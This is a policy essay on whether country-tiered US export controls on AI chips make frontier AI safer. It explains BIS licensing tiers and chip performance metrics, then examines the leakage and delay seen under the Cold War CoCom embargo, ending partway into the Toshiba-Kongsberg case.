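# Do country-tiered controls on AI chips and models make frontier AI safer?

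## How tiered controls work and how they could affect safety

Export controls are laws that make a seller get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In a tiered regime, the government sorts other countries into groups, and the same item can go freely to one group, under conditions to another, and hardly at all to a third. Western states ran a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through CoCom, an informal coordinating committee. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have placed the whole world in three tiers.

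Officials defend the chip rules mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the rules aim to limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Whether such rules also make frontier AI safer is a separate question that depends a good deal on what buyers do after they are refused chips.

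### Why governments control chips and not ideas

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is far easier to govern than the other two. Data, algorithms and trained models can easily be copied without the owner losing the original. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one data centre at a time, and a customs officer can stop it at a port.

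Frontier AI training is hard to hide because it uses thousands of chips or more, wired together in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, puts the Colossus cluster of the AI company xAI at 150,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in June 2025, along with 80,000 newer ones. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the H100s alone could draw about 105 megawatts, not counting cooling.

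Few companies can make such chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the H100. A government with influence over a handful of firms can therefore affect which chips the rest of the world can buy, but it can't control access to mathematics or training data in the same way.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a generation of chips stays in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so a stockpile bought before a ban loses value over time but is still useful in the meantime. When companies complained in 2022 that the first chip rules had taken effect too quickly, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on parts for supercomputers.

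These arguments hold only while access to compute limits what AI developers can build. Sastry and colleagues say this could change, because better algorithms get more out of each chip and narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) takes the second point further, arguing that compute limits began as a proxy for harm and became the goal itself, so people with less restricted hardware can still develop targeting, autonomy and cyber capabilities. This seems right for specialised military tools, but it applies less to the large general-purpose systems that this debate is mostly about, because compute has been central to their progress. Even for those systems, a state denied access can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy and run, and build on it without repeating the original training.

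### Licences, country groups and foreign-made chips

A licence is permission for a particular export. How hard it is to export depends on whether the seller needs a licence and on the policy officials use to review the application. Under a presumption of approval, the seller can expect to get the licence unless officials find a reason to refuse it. A presumption of denial is the reverse, and case-by-case review starts with no presumption.

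The 2023 rule combined these with existing country lists in US export law. Sellers of advanced AI chips needed a licence for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country also appeared in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners. D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Sellers could ship to Germany without a licence. They needed one for Saudi Arabia, which is in D:4, but officials would presume approval. They also needed one for China or Macau, where officials would presume refusal.

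The licence requirement depends on ownership as well as location, because a Beijing company could otherwise open a subsidiary in Berlin and order chips from there. Subsidiaries of companies based in D:5 countries or Macau need a licence wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring on guidance from May 2026.

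The country lists and licensing presumptions change over time. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that licences have again been required for the three D groups since 19 November 2026. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, meaning that goods move on to a forbidden user after a sale that looked lawful.

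The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad. Without it, the controls would have little effect, because factories in Asia make most advanced chips. The rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. An H100 leaving a factory in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence. The rule also covers chips that foreign companies design for themselves. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) need a BIS licence before they send such chips to certain blacklisted companies. For advanced computing chips, the rule now applies to destinations worldwide.

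The law applies in more places than inspectors can reach. Foreign firms comply largely because they depend on American software and machinery, and the controls also need their governments' cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, attributes the cooperation of chip-producing states to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to alliance politics with the United States, either of which could weaken.

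### Measuring a chip

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes it because chips work faster on shorter numbers, so speed alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16.

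The rule counts only a chip's normal, dense rate, which Lockwood's technical notes list as 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. Multiplying 989.4 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830, and the 8-bit figures give the same result (1,978.9 × 8). NVIDIA's specification lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the normal rate on suitable networks, according to NVIDIA engineers' account of the chip's design.

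Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest heading of the 2023 rule, and the H100 is more than three times over. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls there too if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. Without that second test a manufacturer could slice a powerful design into small legal pieces for the customer to wire back together. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. (The Institute for Progress describes the H100 as almost ten times over the threshold, which fits the 1,600 line and not the 4,800 one.)

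TPP does not account for memory. The H200, a later version of the H100, has the same TPP because it uses the same processor, but its memory is larger and faster. This makes it better for running trained models, where memory speed usually limits performance. Any single metric will miss some differences like this, and buyers and manufacturers have a strong incentive to look for them.

### What would count as safer

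For the purpose of judging tiered controls, frontier AI is safer when developers test their systems for dangerous behaviour and protect them from theft, when few people can get the most dangerous capabilities, and when governments have the time and leverage to agree on rules. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. If there were only two frontier developers and both had stopped testing, few people would have the most dangerous capabilities, but the other conditions would be poorly met.

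The most familiar way tiering could help is by delaying other states' AI development. If a refused state trains its models later, or trains smaller ones, the states ahead of it gain a larger lead, which they can use for testing, security and negotiation. The weak step in this argument is assuming they will use it that way. The Institute for Progress lists the uses of an American lead in compute as training the next generation of models, supporting more AI companies and running more AI. These would extend the lead, but none of them is a safety measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of governments that drop AI safety rules to win a race, describes them as accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. Export controls do not force any government to make that trade, but one that justifies the controls by citing the race may well cite it again as a reason not to regulate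 AI at home.

Tiering could also limit the number of capable actors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, because tracking a scarce material can keep it from people who would use it for mass murder. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to stop smuggling, so that terrorists and small pariah states can't get them. For a great-power rival they rely chiefly on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage a reckless project by the other, so the uranium comparison does not by itself justify withholding chips from China.

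Tiered controls can also use access to chips as a reward. A country that wants chips might accept inspections, physical security requirements or rules on AI developers to get them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the January 2025 rule as offering chips to destinations willing to take on safety and security measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that the same incentive would keep countries in a wider agreement, since they would want to keep their supply. The incentive can only work on countries in the middle, because a state that gets everything anyway has no reason to change its conduct, and neither does one that expects a refusal whatever it does. It also improves safety only if the terms concern safety, which a requirement to drop a Chinese supplier does not.

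The first argument against tiered controls is leakage, meaning everything that reaches an excluded state despite them, whether through diversion, theft, legal exceptions or rented machines. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls assume that someone can check how a chip is used after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent power in the cloud or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, is hard to cover with rules built around shipments because no chip crosses a border. Leakage shortens the delay the controls impose, and it can also hide who is training what. Smuggled chips go unrecorded, so governments may know less under controls that leak badly than they would if chips were sold openly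 and sales were recorded.

Controls can also reduce regulators' visibility without any smuggling. Sastry and colleagues value compute as a tool for regulators partly because sellers and cloud companies can report who is using a lot of it. A developer shut out of the American market has no American supplier to do this reporting. It will use domestic hardware or find methods that need fewer chips, and outsiders will have to guess at the result. However, a sale without conditions reveals little beyond the number of chips. Refusing to sell gives up the chance to attach conditions, and how much that matters depends on whether the seller would have attached any.

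Refusing exports also creates a market for rival suppliers. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods, and BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. Once a competitor can supply the middle tier, the United States also loses leverage over security standards there, and the competitor may require less security from its customers. Defenders of the controls dispute how much they contribute to this. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would pursue its own chip industry regardless, and that Chinese factories fall so far short of demand that American sales would add to China's supply without displacing anything. If that is correct, refusal has little downside in the near term, but the argument applies less once those factories catch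 up.

Finally, tiered controls could make cooperation on safety harder. Limits on dangerous AI will not last long if they bind only one side's developers, so the excluded state must eventually agree to them. It may be less willing to do so if it sees the controls as an attempt to keep it poor or weak. But a state that is behind and short of chips has something to gain from a deal, and the other side can offer chips in the negotiations. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the excluded government believes that anything it does would get the controls lifted.

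### Five questions for any regime

Tiered controls can keep chips from a country without making frontier AI safer. Suppose a refused state gets no chips for five years. If it spends those years building a separate industry whose developers share nothing about their tests, while the leaders use the time to race each other, frontier AI is no safer. Controls that leak may still do some good if they lead a dozen middle-tier countries to guard their data centres properly. Judging a regime on both denial and safety requires answering five questions.

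1. How much leaked? The share of the excluded state's supply that came through the controls matters more than the number of smuggling cases, which partly measures how hard the police were looking.
2. How much delay did the controls gain? The comparison is with what the excluded state would have achieved with open trade, which nobody observes, so any answer in years is an estimate.
3. Did the allies hold together? A supplier who breaks ranks can undo the denial, and quarrels over lost sales can use up goodwill that safety agreements will need.
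4. What did the excluded do instead? Substitution can mean building at home, buying from someone else, or getting by with less.
5. Was the substitute less safe, or less closely watched, than what it replaced? For AI the signs include whether developers publish safety tests, admit outside evaluators and protect their weights. A poor record counts against the controls only if there is reason to think the same developers would have behaved better with access.

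## CoCom and the Soviet Union: how an embargo leaked

CoCom lasted 45 years, longer than any other attempt by a group of powers to keep advanced technology from a rival. Outsiders know a good deal about what got past the embargo because a KGB officer passed thousands of internal documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They never signed a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), describe CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of controlled goods. Most were dual-use goods, with both civilian and military applications, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. Each government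 then enforced the lists at home with its own licensing office and customs service.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the East had to ask the committee for an exception, and a single objection blocked the request. Marks notes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that the United States used this veto most often. To get an exception, a government had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes.

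During détente, the easing of superpower relations in the 1970s, members won exceptions by the thousand each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too, and each had reason not to veto the others' sales because it wanted its own approved.

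The members also enforced the lists unevenly. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States, out of 17 members, controlled re-exports. American law therefore still applied when a foreign buyer resold an American computer, whereas French and Japanese controls ended with the first sale abroad.

CoCom's control lists tended to grow. Early versions included typewriters. In 1976 a Defense Department study, the Bucy Report, argued for controlling manufacturing know-how as well as products, which widened the range of goods officials thought they had to watch. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls over personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno think such growth weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect. The Soviet case mostly supports them, since they judge that CoCom worked reasonably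 well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list.

CoCom sorted countries into more than two tiers. During the Korean War the United States set up a parallel committee, ChinCom, which placed tighter limits on China than those on the Soviet Union. ChinCom merged into CoCom in 1957. By 1983 the United States was treating China more leniently than the Soviet Union. It had moved China into the same licensing group as its West European allies, although it still sorted goods for China into green, yellow and red zones and expected to refuse those in the red zone. Marks attributes the shift to diplomacy, since the United States wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow. A country's tier therefore depended on its political alignment as well as on what it might do with the goods.

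### How the Soviet Union got what it was refused

Soviet buyers often tried to buy legally first. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology allocated scarce foreign currency to buy uncontrolled Western goods. When the committee could not get something openly, it gave the job to the intelligence services, so an export refusal in Paris or Washington could lead to theft.

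The KGB had run a department for scientific espionage since 1963, which, according to Oleson (2024), it upgraded to Directorate T in 1970. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated that by the mid-1980s the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Lind and Mastanduno write of roughly a thousand KGB agents stealing technology worldwide, a figure that seems to include the Moscow staff. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had another 1,500 officers abroad, whose duties all included scientific collection.

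The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, gathered requests from the design bureaus of twelve industries and assigned them to these services. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, which the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the services filled about a third of them. Each year they obtained between 6,000 and 10,000 pieces of hardware and some 100,000 documents. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, many of them NASA reports and conference papers, and export licensing could have done little to stop the Soviets from getting most of those.

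While the VPK sought single samples, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production machinery in bulk through middlemen. Over about a decade they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, both controlled and uncontrolled. Western governments identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversions.

Much of this came to light through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer whose job was to evaluate what Directorate T collected. He photographed about 4,000 documents for the French, who code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The files named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, in ten KGB stations in the West, and gave over a hundred leads to people those officers had recruited. Weiss, the White House official who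 read the files and proposed how to exploit them, concluded in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. The Pentagon's figure of one-third is an annual rate, and unfilled requests stayed on the list, so the two figures may not conflict.

In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, estimated that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had acquired came through their intelligence services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* gave about 70 percent for the most significant items. These figures describe how the technology arrived, not how much of it the embargo should have stopped, and McMahon's includes information that Soviet officers collected openly. A Pentagon figure is a better measure of leakage. Of the acquisitions that Soviet officials ranked as most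 valuable for military research, about 76 percent had probably been classified, embargoed or under some other Western government control. Controls therefore usually covered the items that mattered most but failed to keep them from the Soviets.

Two-thirds of the requests on the annual list went unfilled, which the Pentagon took as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security had an effect. That is a reasonable inference, but the requests are a loose measure of need. The list grew by about 15 percent a year, possibly because successful thefts encouraged more requests.

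Western governments had made the collectors' work easier. Senator Sam Nunn said at the hearings published as the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982) that more than one administration had given enforcement too little attention and money. The Farewell files changed that. In remarks filed with Keatley's *Letter to John McMahon from Anne Keatley* (1984), McMahon recalled that the allies had paid attention once Washington told them the issue was "robbery" and not trade. European governments expelled over 100 Soviets in the following year. Weiss counts about 200 intelligence officers and sources expelled or compromised, and credits this with the collapse of Line X in Europe. The biggest single improvement in CoCom's enforcement therefore came from a defector and expulsions, without any change to the lists.

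### Seven computers by way of South Africa

Richard Mueller, a West German trader, had been supplying Soviet buyers with controlled electronics since the early 1970s. At one time he had more than 75 firms in six countries. His best-known deal involved the VAX, a powerful minicomputer made by the Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts. Soviet factories wanted it for designing microelectronics.

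The American government put Mueller on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. Time reported that he still acquired two VAX machines between 1981 and 1983 by ordering them from Digital's West German subsidiary through a firm he controlled, Deutsche Integrated Time, and that both machines disappeared.

He used dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany to buy the next batch, seven large VAXes with related hardware and software. The firms appeared to be ordinary customers in countries that could receive the machines. Digital apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), and from there it went by sea to northern Europe.

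American officials then learned of the shipment and warned the West Germans that a Swedish container ship, the Elgaren, was bringing Soviet-bound contraband into Hamburg. The warning came one day before the ship was due, and the ship would be in port for only seven hours. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, and that three appeal judges overturned the refusal as the deadline approached. West German customs detained the equipment on 9 November 1983, the date given in *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), in which the US Treasury Secretary thanked the West German finance minister.

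Other crates had reached Helsingborg in southern Sweden. Swedish police and customs officers watched four of them over a weekend later that month and stopped them on the Monday, one hour before they were due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The cargo therefore went from the United States to South Africa, and then some of it went to Hamburg and the rest to Helsingborg. Tech Monitor puts the Scandinavian leg before the West German seizure, but that order does not fit the dates of the two interceptions.

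The Pentagon then took the VAXes and traded them to the US Air Force for an old IBM mainframe, which it used to track export licences. A notice in the new computer centre dedicated the centre to the KGB for funding the project.

Galeev and Sastry list this diversion among those that directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. Only machines that reached the Soviet Union could have done that, and the Pentagon described the 1983 shipment as an attempt and reported that Sweden and West Germany had seized much of it. The two earlier VAXes are more likely to have helped, but American officials could only assume where those had gone. A tip-off stopped Mueller with only hours to spare, after the blacklist and the dealer's own checks had failed to.

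### A deal for the neutral countries

Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and did not belong to CoCom, so traders there could sell goods to the East that traders in CoCom members such as West Germany could not. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that about $11 million worth of specialised computers and related equipment had legally passed through Austria to East Germany in two shipments that summer. American officials thought the equipment had probably gone on to the Soviet Union.

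Washington responded by offering neutral countries a better tier. In 1985 Congress amended the Export Administration Act so that a country outside CoCom could get the same licensing treatment as a member if it adopted comparable controls. Neutral governments that agreed got their industries quicker access to American computers and components, and in exchange they used their own customs officers and courts to police re-exports. By CoCom's last years, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were classed as cooperating countries.

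The Austrian shipments came a year after the amendment, so the law did not close the gap at once. But the offer was sensibly designed. The neutrals had a lot to gain, they could accept without joining a military alliance or naming an enemy, and the United States asked for something a small government could deliver. This is the best Cold War precedent for the idea that a middle tier can earn access through good conduct, although the only conduct Washington asked for was export enforcement.

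### Estimates of the delay

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate of the embargo's effect, though Mountain was judging a policy he helped run. Shortly afterwards, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets apply integrated circuits to weapons faster than expected.

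The Pentagon estimated in 1985 that Soviet microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years behind the West in the mid-1970s and was four to six years behind a decade later. It attributed Soviet advances mostly to imported manufacturing equipment. By that estimate, the Soviets closed about six years of the gap in ten years with the embargo in force. No one knows how much of the gap they would have closed without it.

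These estimates are hard to reconcile. If the gap in the 1970s was over ten years, Mountain's two to five years must be either the part he credited to controls or a measure of something different. Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. That is consistent with the Pentagon's four to six years only if the gap widened very quickly after 1985 or if the Pentagon, which was arguing for tighter controls, had made the Soviets look closer than they were. Both explanations may be true. The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares the best laboratory samples or what factories can produce in volume, and Soviet industry was much worse at volume production.

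Stolen technology also saved time on components without getting weapons into service sooner. Soviet officials calculated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years and $55 million of research. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers had reasons to inflate such savings. It also found that the time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon had stayed about the same. Engineers had used the stolen work to make the weapons more sophisticated.

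The embargo seems to have worked best for the largest computers, probably because few companies made them, each one was conspicuous, and a buyer could not assemble one from parts on the open market. In 1974 President Nixon approved a policy, based on a study Weiss had led, that allowed exports of moderately more powerful machines to Communist countries but prohibited exports of the biggest, the kind used for nuclear-weapons calculations and codebreaking. According to Weiss, Line X never obtained a supercomputer design and Soviet engineers could not build such a machine alone. He was judging his own policy, but Sagdeev also treated the missing supercomputer as the most striking sign of Soviet backwardness. Galeev and Sastry do include supercomputers in their sample of smuggled machines, but they also use the word for the VAX, which the Pentagon classed as a superminicomputer.

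### Why copying IBM kept the Soviet Union behind

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base their main line of computers on IBM's, so that the machines could run programs already written for IBM computers. The series, called Ryad, copied the architecture of the IBM 360 and later the 370. In the mid-1970s the VPK's list included a request, assigned to the KGB, for technical documents on several models of the 370 and data on its operating system, none of it older than 1974.

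Soviet chipmakers worked the same way. The Pentagon traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals. One microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers worked the American part number into its name.

Copying causes a delay because engineers have to obtain the original, take it apart, work out how it was made and then equip a factory. IBM announced the 360 in 1964 and the 370 in 1970, while the first Ryad machines, modelled on the 360, appeared only in the early 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller's point that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to something better. Copying also got harder with each generation. The Pentagon expected the gap to widen again because copying newer circuits would require the Soviets to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master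 processing steps that cannot be worked out from the finished chip.

Smuggled equipment also comes without support from the manufacturer's engineers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* describes a $70,000 system for enhancing aerial and satellite photographs that had reached the Soviet Union illegally through Britain. The Soviets asked its American manufacturer to upgrade it, and federal agents in California seized it when it came back for the work.

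Even when Soviet organisations had the equipment, they used it badly. Galeev and Sastry, drawing on Soviet archives, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they stopped a line to install something new.

The embargo did not create these habits. The economist Philip Hanson found that importing a good deal of Western plant left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on further imports. In one factory, managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Open trade in computers would have given the Soviet Union newer machines than the ones it managed to copy, but probably not a competitive computer industry.

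### Did the embargo work?

Lind and Mastanduno believe that the West kept its lead mainly because of Soviet weakness. In their account, the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted through theft, smuggling and legal exceptions, but could not absorb it or spread it through an economy run on quotas. They allow that controls "plausibly contributed" to the Western lead and cite Hanson's judgment that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But they say the embargo failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, since the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades.

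Marks gives the embargo far more credit. He thinks it only a slight exaggeration to call export controls, along with NATO, the key factor in the West's victory. His evidence is weak for so large a claim. He says visitors to Russia after the fall of the Berlin Wall found a society resembling America in the early 1950s, but central planning can explain a shortage of decent shoes in a way that an embargo on strategic goods cannot. Marks also says the Soviet bloc's voluntary isolation was itself a barrier and made the controls easier to enforce, which makes it harder to tell what the controls added.

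Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom essentially worked, though they call enforcement its Achilles heel. Galeev and Sastry, Lind, and Mastanduno agree on nearly all the facts but differ over what would have happened with open trade. The case for Soviet weakness shows that the Soviets made poor use of single machines that arrived late, without manuals or service contracts, but not that they would have made equally poor use of thousands of current machines that came with training and spare parts. The record of the chemical industry suggests that they would still have lagged, but their lack of supercomputers suggests that the embargo deprived them of something they could not replace.

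I think most of the evidence fits a few years in electronics and more for the largest computers, though I can't settle on an exact number here.

### Safety and the Soviet bloc

CoCom's members wanted to preserve a military lead, and nobody set out to measure whether the embargo made computers or weapons safer. The nearest equivalent to the AI question is whether the West used its lead to reduce danger. Weiss is proud that the Soviet collection effort collapsed just as Reagan began his military build-up, started his missile-defence programme and introduced stealth aircraft. The West used its lead to build weapons, and the history of export controls does not settle the old argument over whether those weapons made war less likely.

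The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first strategic arms agreements in 1972 and a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles in 1987, all while CoCom was in force. Some State Department officials wanted to ease the controls to encourage Soviet cooperation on arms control. So an embargo does not always prevent cooperation on safety. But the Soviet Union had a large arsenal to bargain with and a strong fear of nuclear war, and these may have mattered much more than access to computers.

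The effect on Western knowledge of Soviet technology was mostly bad. Diverters falsified licences and end users, so officials often did not know which Western machines the Soviets had or how they were using them. According to Weiss, American intelligence in the early 1970s had no instructions to collect on the subject and few if any sources, and the scale became clear only with Vetrov's files. Legal trade was not much better. Western firms openly helped to equip the Kama River truck plant, and the sellers knew where their equipment was but had no say over its use. The plant's trucks carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979.

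There are only hints about whether the substitutes were more dangerous than the originals. The Pentagon mentioned reliability problems in Soviet computers for cruise missiles. Weiss claims that American agencies deliberately fed defective goods into Line X's channels, including altered chips that ended up in military equipment, flawed turbines for a gas pipeline and faulty plans that disrupted chemical plants. The story rests largely on his own account. If it is true, the United States used Soviet dependence on smuggled parts to make Soviet industry and weapons less reliable. Any black market in components carries this risk, which open purchase would have largely avoided.

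Mainframes and machine tools are also a limited comparison for frontier AI. A Ryad computer was slower than an IBM and broke down more often, but it was no more likely to do something its operators had not intended, and no Soviet institute was skipping a safety test that IBM would have run. The Soviet case can therefore inform estimates of leakage and delay for AI chips, but whether excluded developers build less careful systems has to be studied in AI itself.

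## Toshiba, Kongsberg and the gas pipeline: when allies broke ranks

CoCom worked only if its members refused the same sales, and two disputes in the 1980s showed how easily that could fail. In 1982 four European governments openly defied American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, having never agreed to them. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had secretly sold machines to a Leningrad shipyard, breaking CoCom rules that their own governments had agreed to enforce.

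### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

The Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 5,700 kilometres to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the pipeline needed compressors along its route, and Western European firms had contracts to supply them. The hardest part to make was the rotor, which General Electric had patented.

Poland's Communist government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible and banned American sales to the Soviet Union of equipment and technical data for refining and transmitting oil and gas. The ban took effect on 30 December and stopped General Electric from shipping its rotors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). It left a gap, because the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique had a General Electric licence and the plant to make the rotors itself.

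In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. He used a section of the Export Administration Act that lets a president restrict exports for foreign policy reasons. Washington also cited the firms' contracts. General Electric's licensees had agreed to follow US regulations when they sold the technology, or products made with it, to third countries, according to another Congressional Research Service (1982) paper. On that ground the administration told General Electric to stop AEG-Kanis of West Germany, John Brown of Britain and Nuovo Pignone of Italy from putting American parts into Soviet compressors. The reasoning is close to that of today's foreign direct product rule.

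The Europeans objected that Washington was changing deals that had already been signed. Peter Rees, the British trade minister, told Parliament that the measures were "unacceptable" because they interfered with existing contracts and extended American jurisdiction abroad (Hansard, *United States of America Sanctions*, 1982). The European Community (1982) formally asked Washington to withdraw them. The Europeans had not broken any CoCom rule, since CoCom allowed its members to sell the Soviet Union oil and gas equipment.

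The allies also resented that British engineers were losing work while American farmers could sell to Moscow. Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 to keep a campaign promise. According to an analysis in Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, this robbed the pipeline sanctions of legitimacy. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally in Europe, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Washington did have a serious concern about European dependence on Soviet energy, which the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) put at the centre of its defence of the sanctions. But the firms had already signed their contracts, and the United States was offering them nothing in return for breaking them.

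In July the French government ordered its firms to deliver. In August it gave the same order to the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Dallas company. The subsidiary then had to disobey either Paris or Washington. In response, the Commerce Department cut companies in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany off from American oil and gas technology. By early September a Soviet freighter in Scotland was loading John Brown's equipment.

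Washington gave way in November. Thatcher told Parliament that Reagan had lifted both the June and the original December measures, according to Hansard's *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*. Reagan presented this as a trade, announcing that the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives and would strengthen controls on strategic goods. France denied being part of any such bargain. By trying to control its allies' exports, the United States lost even the restrictions it had placed on its own companies. The Soviet Union was "virtually unaffected", a phrase quoted in Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

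The quarrel did less lasting harm than the rhetoric suggested. The French foreign minister had warned of the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance, but from late 1983 Britain, West Germany and Italy accepted new American nuclear missiles.

### How Toshiba and Kongsberg made the sale

A milling machine cuts metal with a spinning tool, and each axis is a direction in which the machine can move or tilt. A ship's propeller blade curves in several directions, so a machine that can move along many axes at the same time cuts it more accurately. In the early 1980s, CoCom's rules let members sell the Soviet bloc only controllers that guided two axes at a time.

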